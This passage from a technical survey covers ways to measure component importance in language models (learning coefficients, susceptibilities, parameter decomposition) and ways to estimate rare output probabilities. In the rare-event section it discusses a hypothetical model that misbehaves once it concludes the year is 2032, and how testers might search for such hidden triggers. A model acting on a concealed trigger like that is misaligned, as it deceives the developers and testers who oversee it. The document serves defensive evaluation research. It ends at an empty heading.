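The coefficient λ is the number of times the volume halves when the tolerance ε halves. If the component has a single weight w and the loss rises as w², the tolerated range has a width of 2√ε and λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the range shrinks more slowly and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss under q′ adds nothing to λ. A high λ therefore means that good predictions on q′ require precise values for much of the component.

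The volume is impossible to compute for a real network, so Wang and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones, using a noisy form of gradient descent that changes only the chosen component's weights. The estimate is proportional to the average rise in loss over these samples.

They applied this to a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no neurons, trained on part of the Pile. Its second layer has two induction heads and six "multigram" heads, which mostly predict common sequences of tokens. Code contains a lot of repeated syntax and variable names, so they predicted that switching q′ from the Pile to GitHub code would raise the coefficients of the induction heads and lower those of heads specialised in sequences that are uncommon in code. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on the Pile, but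 one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. They also ablated each induction head and read the passages where the loss rose most. The passages for the head with the higher coefficient on code had more punctuation and special characters, which supports the result, though these passages have the usual weakness of top examples.

The chosen text can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues used the output of a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler patterns that such a model can predict. Partway through training, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads fell on this text relative to the Pile. They guessed that these heads had begun to support heads in the second layer. To test this, they took a second-layer head that closes brackets and replaced what it received from the first-layer heads with mean values. The loss rose for nested brackets, but by the end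 of training it hardly changed for simple ones. The first-layer heads therefore matter to this head for only some of the brackets it closes.

These conclusions depend on the sampler and on the assumption, which is hard to verify, that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the values of their estimates are accurate, but they have reason to trust the order, which is all that the comparison between the induction heads requires. Each coefficient also covers a whole distribution of inputs, so it can show that one head is more important for code than another, but not on which lines.

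### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how a component responds when the data distribution begins to shift. They mix a small share h of a new distribution q′ into the original q:

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′.

They then consider a probability distribution over the network's weights that favours low loss on q_h and stays near the trained weights:

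p_h(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · L_h(w)) × prior(w).

L_h is the loss on q_h, the prior is centred on the trained weights, n is a sample size and β sets how strongly low loss is preferred. For a component C, let φ(w) be the rise in the original loss when only C's weights vary. The susceptibility of C to the shift is

χ = (1/nβ) × the derivative of the average of φ under p_h, at h = 0.

No retraining is necessary to calculate this. Write ΔL for the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Differentiating the logarithm of p_h gives −nβ(ΔL − average ΔL), and therefore

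χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where the covariance is over weights sampled for the original data. Replacing the loss on q′ with the loss on a single token gives a susceptibility for that token in its context, and averaging these over q′ recovers χ.

After subtracting each component's average, the researchers can interpret the sign. A negative value means that changes to the component that worsen the model overall also tend to make this token less probable, as expected if the component helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the component suppresses the token.

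Baker and colleagues calculated these values for the same two-layer architecture, with about three million parameters, on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then looked for the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. The leading combination was nearly uniform across heads and separated the ends of words from their beginnings. It accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The next combination accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, and separated the induction heads, and the first-layer heads that supply them with information, from all the others. This separation is unlikely to be noise, because it appeared in all four training runs that they examined.

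The per-token susceptibilities had very little correlation with the rise in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that a large susceptibility is poor evidence that a token belongs to a component's domain as this report defines it. Ablation removes a component's output, while a susceptibility concerns small, loss-preserving changes to the weights.

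The result also depends on the distribution over weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. When the researchers replaced p_h with a plain Gaussian, which ignores the loss, they found 288, and the values for different components became almost interchangeable. Baker and colleagues say that sampling quality is their main limitation and that the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

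*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't test whether a response is reproducible, because it estimates an average over nearby weights and never continues training on the shifted data. The definition is also first-order, so it describes the response to a small shift and may be wrong for a large one. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) partly addresses this by estimating responses around distributions other than the training distribution.

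### Learning which weights each input needs

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, estimates importance separately for every token. It also learns its own components instead of starting from attention heads. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents,

W ≈ Σ U_c · V_cᵀ,

plus a small remainder that makes the sum exact. Given an activation vector x, a subcomponent computes the single number V_c · x and adds that multiple of the vector U_c to the output. The number, scaled by the length of U_c, is its activation.

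A second trained network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 0 means the subcomponent is predicted to be unnecessary there. To test these values, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a number m between its g and 1, then measures the KL divergence between the model's new predictions and its original ones. Training keeps this divergence low while penalising subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

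An easier test would set every m equal to g, which removes all the unimportant subcomponents at once. The researchers describe a decomposition that passes this test but is just a lookup table with no relation to the model's mechanisms. It has one subcomponent for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is called unimportant on every other. The decomposition fails if the test leaves some of the unimportant subcomponents switched on, because they add unrelated output.

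Cancellation causes a similar problem. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes a lot, so the stricter test marks both as important. If two subcomponents back each other up, removing either one alone is harmless but removing both is not, so at least one has to be marked as important, though the test doesn't determine which.

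Random values of m tend to miss the harmful combinations, so VPD also uses gradient ascent to find values that damage the output as much as possible. In one example that shows how much this matters, the model is given "The princess lost" and predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The researchers looked for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, first without the adversarial search and then with it.

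| Subcomponents marked as important | Probability of "her", all others removed | Others scaled at random | Others scaled adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six form a neat explanation, in which one path carries information about gender from "princess" and the other responds to "lost". They also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But they give "her" a much higher probability than the intact model does, because removing everything else also removes the parts that favour other words. The six are sufficient for the answer but a poor account of how the model reaches it. The set of 150 is a better account, though its adversarial score shows that it is also incomplete.

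A bracket-closing example shows how the effect of an ablation depends on what else has been removed. In the intact model, removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents at one position lowers the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. If the researchers first remove everything marked as unimportant, the same ablation leaves the probability close to 1. If they instead scale those unimportant parts adversarially, the probability falls to 0.021.

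The model has 67 million parameters and was trained on part of the Pile. Its decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 are in use and an average of 205 are important per token. Scaling each subcomponent by its importance raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model reached after 9.4% of its training compute. The important subcomponents therefore account for much of what the model does, but they leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

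The claims that subcomponents are unimportant are less secure. The average KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. The researchers want more robustness but doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that the model doesn't really use. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people are likely to perform, but have no settled rule for how much is enough. Bounding the damage under every replacement would require a proof.

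They also used the importance labels to edit the model. They chose a subcomponent that matters at the start of emoticons and changed its output vector so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked and changed little else. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit, while fine-tuning on ten examples caused more disturbance across the whole dataset. The researchers deliberately picked a behaviour with its own dedicated subcomponents, so this is weak evidence about how well the labels would predict the effects of other edits.

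The importance labels are predictions by a network trained on text from the Pile. If a subcomponent matters only on very rare text, the network could label it unimportant on that text without noticeably raising the average error. An adversarial search over ablations could find the mistake only if that text was in the batch.

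## Estimating behaviour from samples, including rare behaviour

If a component matters only on very rare text, researchers can miss this because their sample contains none of that text. If they draw inputs at random from D, they can use elementary statistics to calculate how large a sample they need. For the rarest behaviours, that sample is too large to run in practice, and several groups have developed methods that need far fewer runs.

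### The error of an average

Suppose a researcher draws N inputs independently from D and computes q(x), the component's output or the size of its effect, on each. The mean of these values is an unbiased estimate of the average of q(x) under D: one sample may give a value that is too high or too low, but over many samples the errors average out to zero. The typical size of the error is

σ / √N,

where σ is the standard deviation of q(x) under D. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many inputs. The number of possible inputs makes no difference.

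If q(x) is 1 when some event occurs and 0 otherwise, its average is the event's probability p. The error in estimating p from N samples, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(Np). Np is the expected number of events in the sample, so the precision depends on how many events the researcher sees, and an error of 10% requires about 100. The invented attention head copies a long number (behaviour C) on 5 tokens in 100,000, so finding 100 cases would take about two million tokens.

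Rare events with large effects also make the average effect harder to estimate. Ablating the invented head raises the loss by an average of 0.0021 per token, and σ is about 0.041. With 10,000 tokens, the typical error is 0.0004, or a fifth of the average. Behaviour C accounts for less than 10% of the average effect but nearly half of σ², because the variance depends on squared effects and 4.0² is 64 times 0.5². Most samples of 10,000 tokens contain no case of C. A researcher with such a sample would usually underestimate the average effect. They would also estimate the typical error at about 0.0003, which is too low because the sample lacks the cases that cause much of the variation.

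### Events that do not occur in the sample

The probability that N independent draws all miss an event is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np).

For behaviour C and 10,000 tokens, the probability of seeing no cases is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so the researcher is more likely to miss C than to find it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires e^(−Np) = 0.05, which gives Np ≈ 3 and N ≈ 60,000 tokens.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that never appeared in the sample. If p were greater than 3/N, the chance of seeing no events in N draws would be below 5%, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound on p. After 10,000 tokens without a case of C, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is six times the true rate.

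This bound still allows an event with a probability of 3 in 10,000. If that event had an effect of 4.0, it would add 0.0012 per token to the average effect, more than half of the head's actual total. The bound also covers only one event in one component. A researcher who calculated it for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads could expect up to about seven of the bounds to be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the researcher would need a bound of about 8/N for each head.

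Tokens from the same document are not independent draws. Suppose one token in 20,000 is a case of C, but the cases occur ten to a document because a few documents are full of account numbers. If documents have 1,000 tokens each, one document in 200 contains any cases. For a 95% chance of finding one, you would need to sample about 600 documents, or 600,000 tokens, compared with 60,000 tokens if they were drawn independently.

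Running a model on more text is often easier than having a person read the results. The invented head is active on only 0.5% of tokens, so a researcher who records its activity on 60,000 tokens has to read about 300 of them to look for C.

### Kinds of behaviour that nobody has seen

The 3/N bound applies to an event that the researcher has defined. For behaviours that nobody has thought of, a researcher can use the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The researcher takes N random cases of a component's activity, sorts them into kinds and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once. If there are N₁ of these, the estimated share of the component's activity that belongs to unseen kinds is

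N₁ / N.

To see why this works, let pᵢ be the probability of kind i. It occurs exactly once in N draws with probability N · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. The expected value of N₁/N is therefore

Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹.

The probability that kind i is still unseen after N − 1 draws is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, so this sum is also the expected total probability of the kinds unseen at that point. One more draw hardly changes it. If a researcher sorts 1,000 cases into 40 kinds and 12 of the kinds occur only once, kinds that have not appeared make up about 12/1,000, or 1.2%, of the component's activity.

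The estimate is much less useful for a component with only a few behaviours. In a sample of 100 active tokens from the invented head, C has a 37% chance of not appearing, and the estimate is then zero even though 1% of the head's activity is unseen. C also has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and the estimate is then 1% even though the sample contains every behaviour. These errors cancel over many samples, but a single sample gives the right answer only if C appears at least twice.

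The estimate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the cases. If they treat every copied name as a separate kind, many kinds will occur only once, and the estimate will be high, with names that have not appeared in the sample accounting for most of it. Kissane and colleagues faced a similar decision when they counted the behaviours of GPT-2 Small's heads.

### Why the results do not carry over to other inputs

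These estimates and bounds assume that the inputs come from D. Under a new distribution D′, an event that never occurred in the sample may be common. Some guarantee carries over to D′ only if the researcher can put a limit on how much the two distributions differ. If no input is more than k times as probable under D′ as under D, the event's probability is at most k times as high, and the bound after N draws from D without an event becomes 3k/N.

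Such a limit is plausible for a modest change, like the code editor in which brackets are ten times as common. It doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the input, since the attacker can send the same triggering text every time, or for kinds of input that had zero probability under D.

The main reason to estimate a probability as small as one in a billion is to bound how often a model fails in deployment by testing it on a different distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest using a test distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. If no input is more than a million times as common in deployment as in this wide distribution, then a failure with a probability below one in a billion under the wide distribution has a probability below one in a thousand in deployment.

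In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but the model might notice an unlikely detail, such as the wrong president. They could instead randomise the details they are unsure of, so that at least a few articles are convincing. An audience member asked how anyone would find a distribution that contains the trigger when some triggers are hard to predict. Randomising only reduces this problem, because the testers still have to think of varying the date. Hilton accepted that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that make it fail, also requires people to come up with plausible situations.

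### Importance sampling

Random sampling spends nearly all its runs on inputs where a rare event doesn't occur. Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution, G, that makes the event more common, and corrects for the change by giving each input a weight:

p = average over x from G of [D(x) / G(x)] × event(x),

where event(x) is 1 if the event occurs on x and 0 if not. An input that is 100 times as common under G as under D counts for only a hundredth as much.

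Suppose a researcher suspects that behaviour C occurs in passages with long numbers, which make up 0.1% of tokens under D. The researcher draws half the sample from these passages and half from all other text. Tokens from the number passages have a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and all other tokens have a weight of about 2. If every case of C is in a number passage, a sample of 10,000 tokens will contain about 250 cases. The estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 5 in 100,000, with a typical error of 6%. An ordinary sample of the same size would contain an average of 0.5 cases.

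Now suppose a tenth of the cases are in other text. About 97.5% of samples will contain none of these cases and give an estimate about 10% too low. In the remaining samples, a single case with a weight of 2 will raise the estimate to about five times the true value. The method is still unbiased, because the rare large overestimates balance the common small underestimates, but a researcher with one sample will usually get a low estimate and be unable to tell from the sample that it is low.

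The underestimate can be much larger with a worse guess about where the event occurs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and points out that the weight of a sequence is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches multiply. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 30 tokens gives a weight of 237. Hilton described the ideal G as one that makes all triggering inputs more common to the same degree. Adversarial training doesn't require this, because one cluster of triggering inputs is enough to train on.

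### Wu and Hilton's experiments

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested rare-event methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions with each token drawn independently, for example from hexadecimal strings, Python code or Spanish text. The rare event was a chosen target token receiving the highest logit, so that the model would output it.

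For each model and distribution, about 4.3 billion random inputs were used to measure the true probabilities, and up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ served as targets. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 runs. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would find even the most common target less than once on average.

They tried two forms of importance sampling. One keeps the tokens independent and uses gradients to estimate how much each token raises the target's logit, then makes the helpful tokens more common. It can't represent interactions between tokens, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. The other form allows for interactions by defining

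G(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(target's logit on x / T),

where a lower T favours high logits more strongly. There is no direct way to draw from this distribution, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. It repeatedly proposes replacing one token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the visited inputs follow G in the long run. The independent-token form did better on the one-layer model and the random walk did better on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models have more complex interactions between tokens.

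Both forms give an estimate of zero if they don't find at least one triggering input, because every term in the average is then zero. Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case where this failure is unavoidable, in which a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible by design, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if one treats the outputs as random.

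### Quadratic logit decomposition

Quadratic logit decomposition, or QLD, doesn't need a triggering input. It works with the vector that the model multiplies by its final matrix to compute the logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record this vector for each.
2. Change to coordinates in which the vector's entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would give the target the highest logit, and note its direction.
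4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of the n² combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

A sorting procedure makes it unnecessary to check the combinations one by one, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion candidates.

For example, suppose the target wins only when a and b are both in their top thousandth. Among 10,000 recorded vectors, about ten have a high a and ten have a high b, but probably none has both. QLD pairs every recorded a with every recorded b, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 successes among 100 million pairs, or one in a million. This estimate is correct if a and b are independent. If a high a never occurred with a high b, the true probability would be zero, but QLD would still estimate one in a million.

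The change of coordinates makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton found that using many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. They conclude that the independence assumption, rather than the sample size, is the main limit on its accuracy.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides the path to a rare event into steps that are not rare. It requires a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to the event, and a series of levels L₁, L₂, … , L_K, of which the last is the event itself. Then

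p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_K₋₁).

Six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The procedure is:

1. Draw a population of, say, 2,000 inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Change each copy at random in a way that respects the original distribution, and undo any change that takes it below the level.
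5. Repeat from the second step until the level reaches the event, and multiply the shares that survived.

If the copies were fully independent after each round of changes, six rounds of 2,000 inputs each would estimate a probability of one in a million with a typical error of about 16%. Ordinary sampling would need about 37 million inputs for the same precision. The advantage disappears if the score stays flat until the event occurs, because there are no intermediate levels to aim for.

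Small random changes are hard to make in text, because replacing one token can change the score abruptly. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore apply splitting to the model's final-layer vectors instead of its inputs. Their score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. They record 65,536 vectors from random inputs and model them with a simple heavy-tailed distribution, rescaled to match their mean and covariance. They then move 2,000 vectors through the levels, keeping about 40% each time, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

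The result is a probability under the simple distribution, which may differ from the true one in the tails. In a small test by Parulekar and Liu on hexadecimal strings with 12 targets, estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 8% of the targets with their standard distribution, and for 92% with a normal distribution, which has thin tails. The method may also find vectors that no text produces.

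Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran their method five times per target, the runs agreed closely, with a median spread of at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The errors varied far more between targets, with a spread of 0.7 to 3.1. Five runs could therefore give nearly the same answer and all be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### How the ranking depends on the penalty

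To compare methods, researchers need a penalty for each wrong estimate. Squared error is unsuitable because mistaking 10⁻⁹ for 10⁻⁷ would barely count. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. It depends only on the ratio of the two, but it penalises underestimates more than overestimates, and it is infinite when the estimate is zero.

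Parulekar and Liu generalise it to a family of penalties with a parameter α that sets this asymmetry. At α = 2 the penalty is essentially the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 1.5 it treats the two directions equally. They also add a small constant that keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero. Leaving that constant out, the penalties are:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
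| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

They tested four methods on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions. The table gives the average penalty, so lower is better.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
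| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting does clearly better than QLD on two models and roughly as well on the third. With heavy penalties for underestimates (α = 2), QLD does better on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, but the penalty for this is light at α = 2. Splitting is less biased overall but makes some very low estimates, which incur severe penalties at α = 2. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure would have reason to prefer QLD's errors, while one with limited time to investigate false alarms might prefer splitting. QLD is also far faster, taking about 1.3 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 408 for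 splitting.

Both forms of importance sampling do badly here because many of their estimates for the rarest targets are zero. Wu and Hilton had found that importance sampling did better than QLD. On the four-layer model, their Itakura–Saito losses were 1.48 for the random walk, 1.92 for independent tokens, 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for guessing a constant. But before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting this curve requires the true probabilities of other targets, which a researcher would not normally have. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the QLD code that had made QLD perform worse.

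The adjusted scores suggest that importance sampling contains useful information about which targets are rarer. The unadjusted scores are more relevant to someone who needs an estimate and can't calibrate it. In that case, an estimate of zero from importance sampling shows only that the search failed.

For the rarest targets, the measured probabilities used as the true values are themselves uncertain. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. Splitting's advantage is mostly on rare targets. For targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models.

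### Applying the methods to components

Both papers estimate how often a model outputs a particular token. More recent work covers longer outputs and larger models, but holds the prompt fixed and studies randomness in the model's responses. Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, then correct the estimate with importance weights. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, in models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters.

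Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a form of splitting that needs no extra training. They pause generation at intervals and group the partial responses by how likely each seems to lead to the event. Then they copy responses in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however they choose the groups, although a poor choice makes it less precise. They use the model's internal vectors to form the groups, but the event is a property of the response.

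None of these experiments estimates how often a component's activation exceeds a threshold. Their results are about outputs, so applying the methods to activations is an extrapolation, which is better supported for some methods than for others.

Importance sampling should be the easiest method to apply to a neuron, because its formula holds for any event. If the network is cut off just after the neuron, the neuron's activation becomes the output, so gradients of the activation can replace gradients of the target's logit. The activation is also an obvious score for splitting, and its increasing values can serve as the levels.

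The standard form of QLD would not improve the estimate for a single neuron. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector it reads, so it exceeds a threshold whenever that vector extends far enough in one particular direction. In QLD's coordinates, the shortest vector that activates the neuron points in this direction, so a alone determines whether the neuron exceeds the threshold. Combining each a with every b then gives the same share of activating vectors as the original n samples. Wu and Hilton discuss this case in general terms and note that QLD has no advantage over ordinary sampling there. To improve on ordinary sampling, a researcher would have to choose a different direction, so that both a and b affect the result, and check that the two are close to independent.

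Attention heads are harder because their output depends on the vectors at all earlier positions. A method that samples vectors instead of text would need a realistic joint distribution for the whole sequence. Parulekar and Liu needed a distribution for only one vector and still had trouble with its tails.

For many purposes, a large effect, e(x) > t, would be a more useful event to look for than a high activation. In the invented head, the event "ablation raises the loss by more than 3" would pick out behaviour C even if nobody had thought of account numbers. Testing each input requires two runs of the network, but we could still use importance sampling to search for inputs with a large effect.

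Another difficulty is that importance weights require the probability of each input under D. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they drew every token independently. Nobody can calculate it for ordinary web text, so they suggest using text from a generative model, whose probabilities are known. The estimate would then apply to that model's text and could be wrong for rare passages that the model seldom produces. Parulekar and Liu's method avoids this problem because it only needs a sample from D, but it relies on the distribution they assume for the vectors.

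A component could also respond to a trigger that is as hard to find as an input with a chosen hash. Importance sampling would then give an estimate of zero with any realistic number of samples, and splitting would also fail if the activation stayed flat until the whole trigger was present. Hilton hopes that methods that examine a network's structure, including those that make estimates from its weights without sampling, will eventually handle such cases. Such a method might identify three neurons that would cause a failure if they all fired at once, even though nobody knows an input that makes them do so.

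## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running inputs

To make a mechanistic estimate of a component's average activation, a researcher calculates how the weights transform the input distribution, without running sampled inputs through the network. The calculation starts from a summary of that distribution, such as the mean and variance of each input. It uses the weights to turn this into a summary of the first layer's activations, then of the second layer's, and so on.

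Estimating behaviour from the weights alone requires an input distribution that someone can write down as a formula, which nobody can do for ordinary text. Most of the research therefore uses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks made only of layers of neurons, and inputs drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It mainly covers networks with random weights, as they are before training. Much of it comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton also ran their rare-output experiments.

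### One neuron

Suppose a network has n inputs and n neurons in each layer, and each weight is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 2/n. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum z of the inputs, then outputs h = ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. Its mean here is 0, and its variance is the sum of the n squared weights, which is close to 2. If the variance is exactly 2, the standard deviation σ is √2, and

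E[h] = σ / √(2π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.564,

E[h²] = σ² / 2 = 1.

The second result holds because z² has a mean of 2 and, by symmetry, positive values of z contribute half of it. The variance of the output is 1 − 0.564² ≈ 0.682.

These values are exact and take a few operations to compute. By sampling, it would take about 21,000 inputs to estimate the mean output with a typical error of 1%. If the sum has a mean μ other than zero, the formula is

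E[h] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

### Why the next layer is harder

A neuron in the second layer adds up outputs of the first. The mean of this sum is easy to find, because it is always the sum of the outputs' means. But the neuron's mean output also depends on how the sum varies, which is harder to find. The first-layer outputs are not Gaussian, because each is zero half the time, and they are not independent, because they all depend on the same inputs.

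For example, consider a second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are first-layer outputs. The difference h₁ − h₂ has a mean of 0 however the first-layer sums z₁ and z₂ are related, but its variance depends on that relationship.

| Relationship | Variance of h₁ − h₂ | Mean output if the difference were Gaussian | True mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ always equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
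| z₁ and z₂ independent | 1.36 | 0.466 | 0.399 |
| z₂ always equal to −z₁ | 2 | 0.564 | 0.564 |

Assuming the two outputs are independent would give 0.466 in all three cases. Tracking their covariance corrects the first and last rows. The middle row still has an error because the distribution is not Gaussian.

Both problems are milder in a wide network. A sum of hundreds of outputs is usually much closer to Gaussian than a difference between two. At a width of 256, the covariance between the sums of two first-layer neurons is typically about 0.125, compared with a variance of 2 for each. But the covariances of all 32,640 pairs together typically shift the variance of a second-layer sum by about 0.09. Any error from ignoring them carries into every later layer.

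### Cumulant propagation

Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. For the difference between two independent outputs, the third-order cumulant is zero because the outputs are equally skewed and the skews cancel. The fourth-order cumulant is about 2.24, and a standard correction that uses it lowers the estimate from 0.466 to 0.442, about a third of the way to the true value.

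Cumulant propagation carries these statistics through the network up to some maximum order K. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give a detailed version and analyse its error. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.) With K = 2, the procedure is:

1. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input, and a covariance of 0 for every pair.
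2. Multiply by the weights. If W is the layer's weight matrix, the means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat each neuron's sum as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of its output.
4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply the covariance of their sums by the probability that the first is active and the probability that the second is active.
5. Repeat from the second step for the next layer.

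The second step adds no error. The third step is approximate after the first layer, because the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian. The fourth step keeps only the first term of a series, which works because covariances between different neurons are small. If two first-layer sums have a covariance of 0.125 and each neuron is active half the time, the fourth step gives an output covariance of 0.031, which is about 2% too low.

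The same shortcut would give a neuron's own variance as 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5, when the true value is 0.682. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately. When K is odd, they also track a single total from the next order. Without these details, the error stopped shrinking as the network became wider.

Higher orders take much more computation. At a width of 256, the third-order cumulants have about 17 million entries and the fourth-order cumulants have about 4.3 billion, though many are duplicates. Wu and colleagues found a factorised form that reduces the computation by about a factor of n when K is three or more.

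### Results on random networks

To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs a number of operations proportional to only n/ε², which is smaller by a factor of n. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². They expect the result to extend to ReLU, which isn't a polynomial.

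When K = 2, multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights takes about n³ operations per layer, as many as running n samples. For the same amount of computation, the squared error of covariance propagation shrinks as 1/n², compared with 1/n for sampling.

The proof covers the average error over random choices of weights. It doesn't bound the error for a particular network, so a good estimate of this kind is weaker than a full characterisation.

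Wu and colleagues also tested the method on ReLU networks with a width of 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to measure the true means. With four hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, their methods did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

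Depth causes trouble because each layer adds approximation error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

(L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers. Their measurements roughly fit this. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

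The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* counts arithmetic operations rather than running time. Hilton says there that the methods often take longer to run than sampling, because the team made no serious attempt to optimise them for the hardware. That is probably fixable, but the current code may not save time.

### Rare activations

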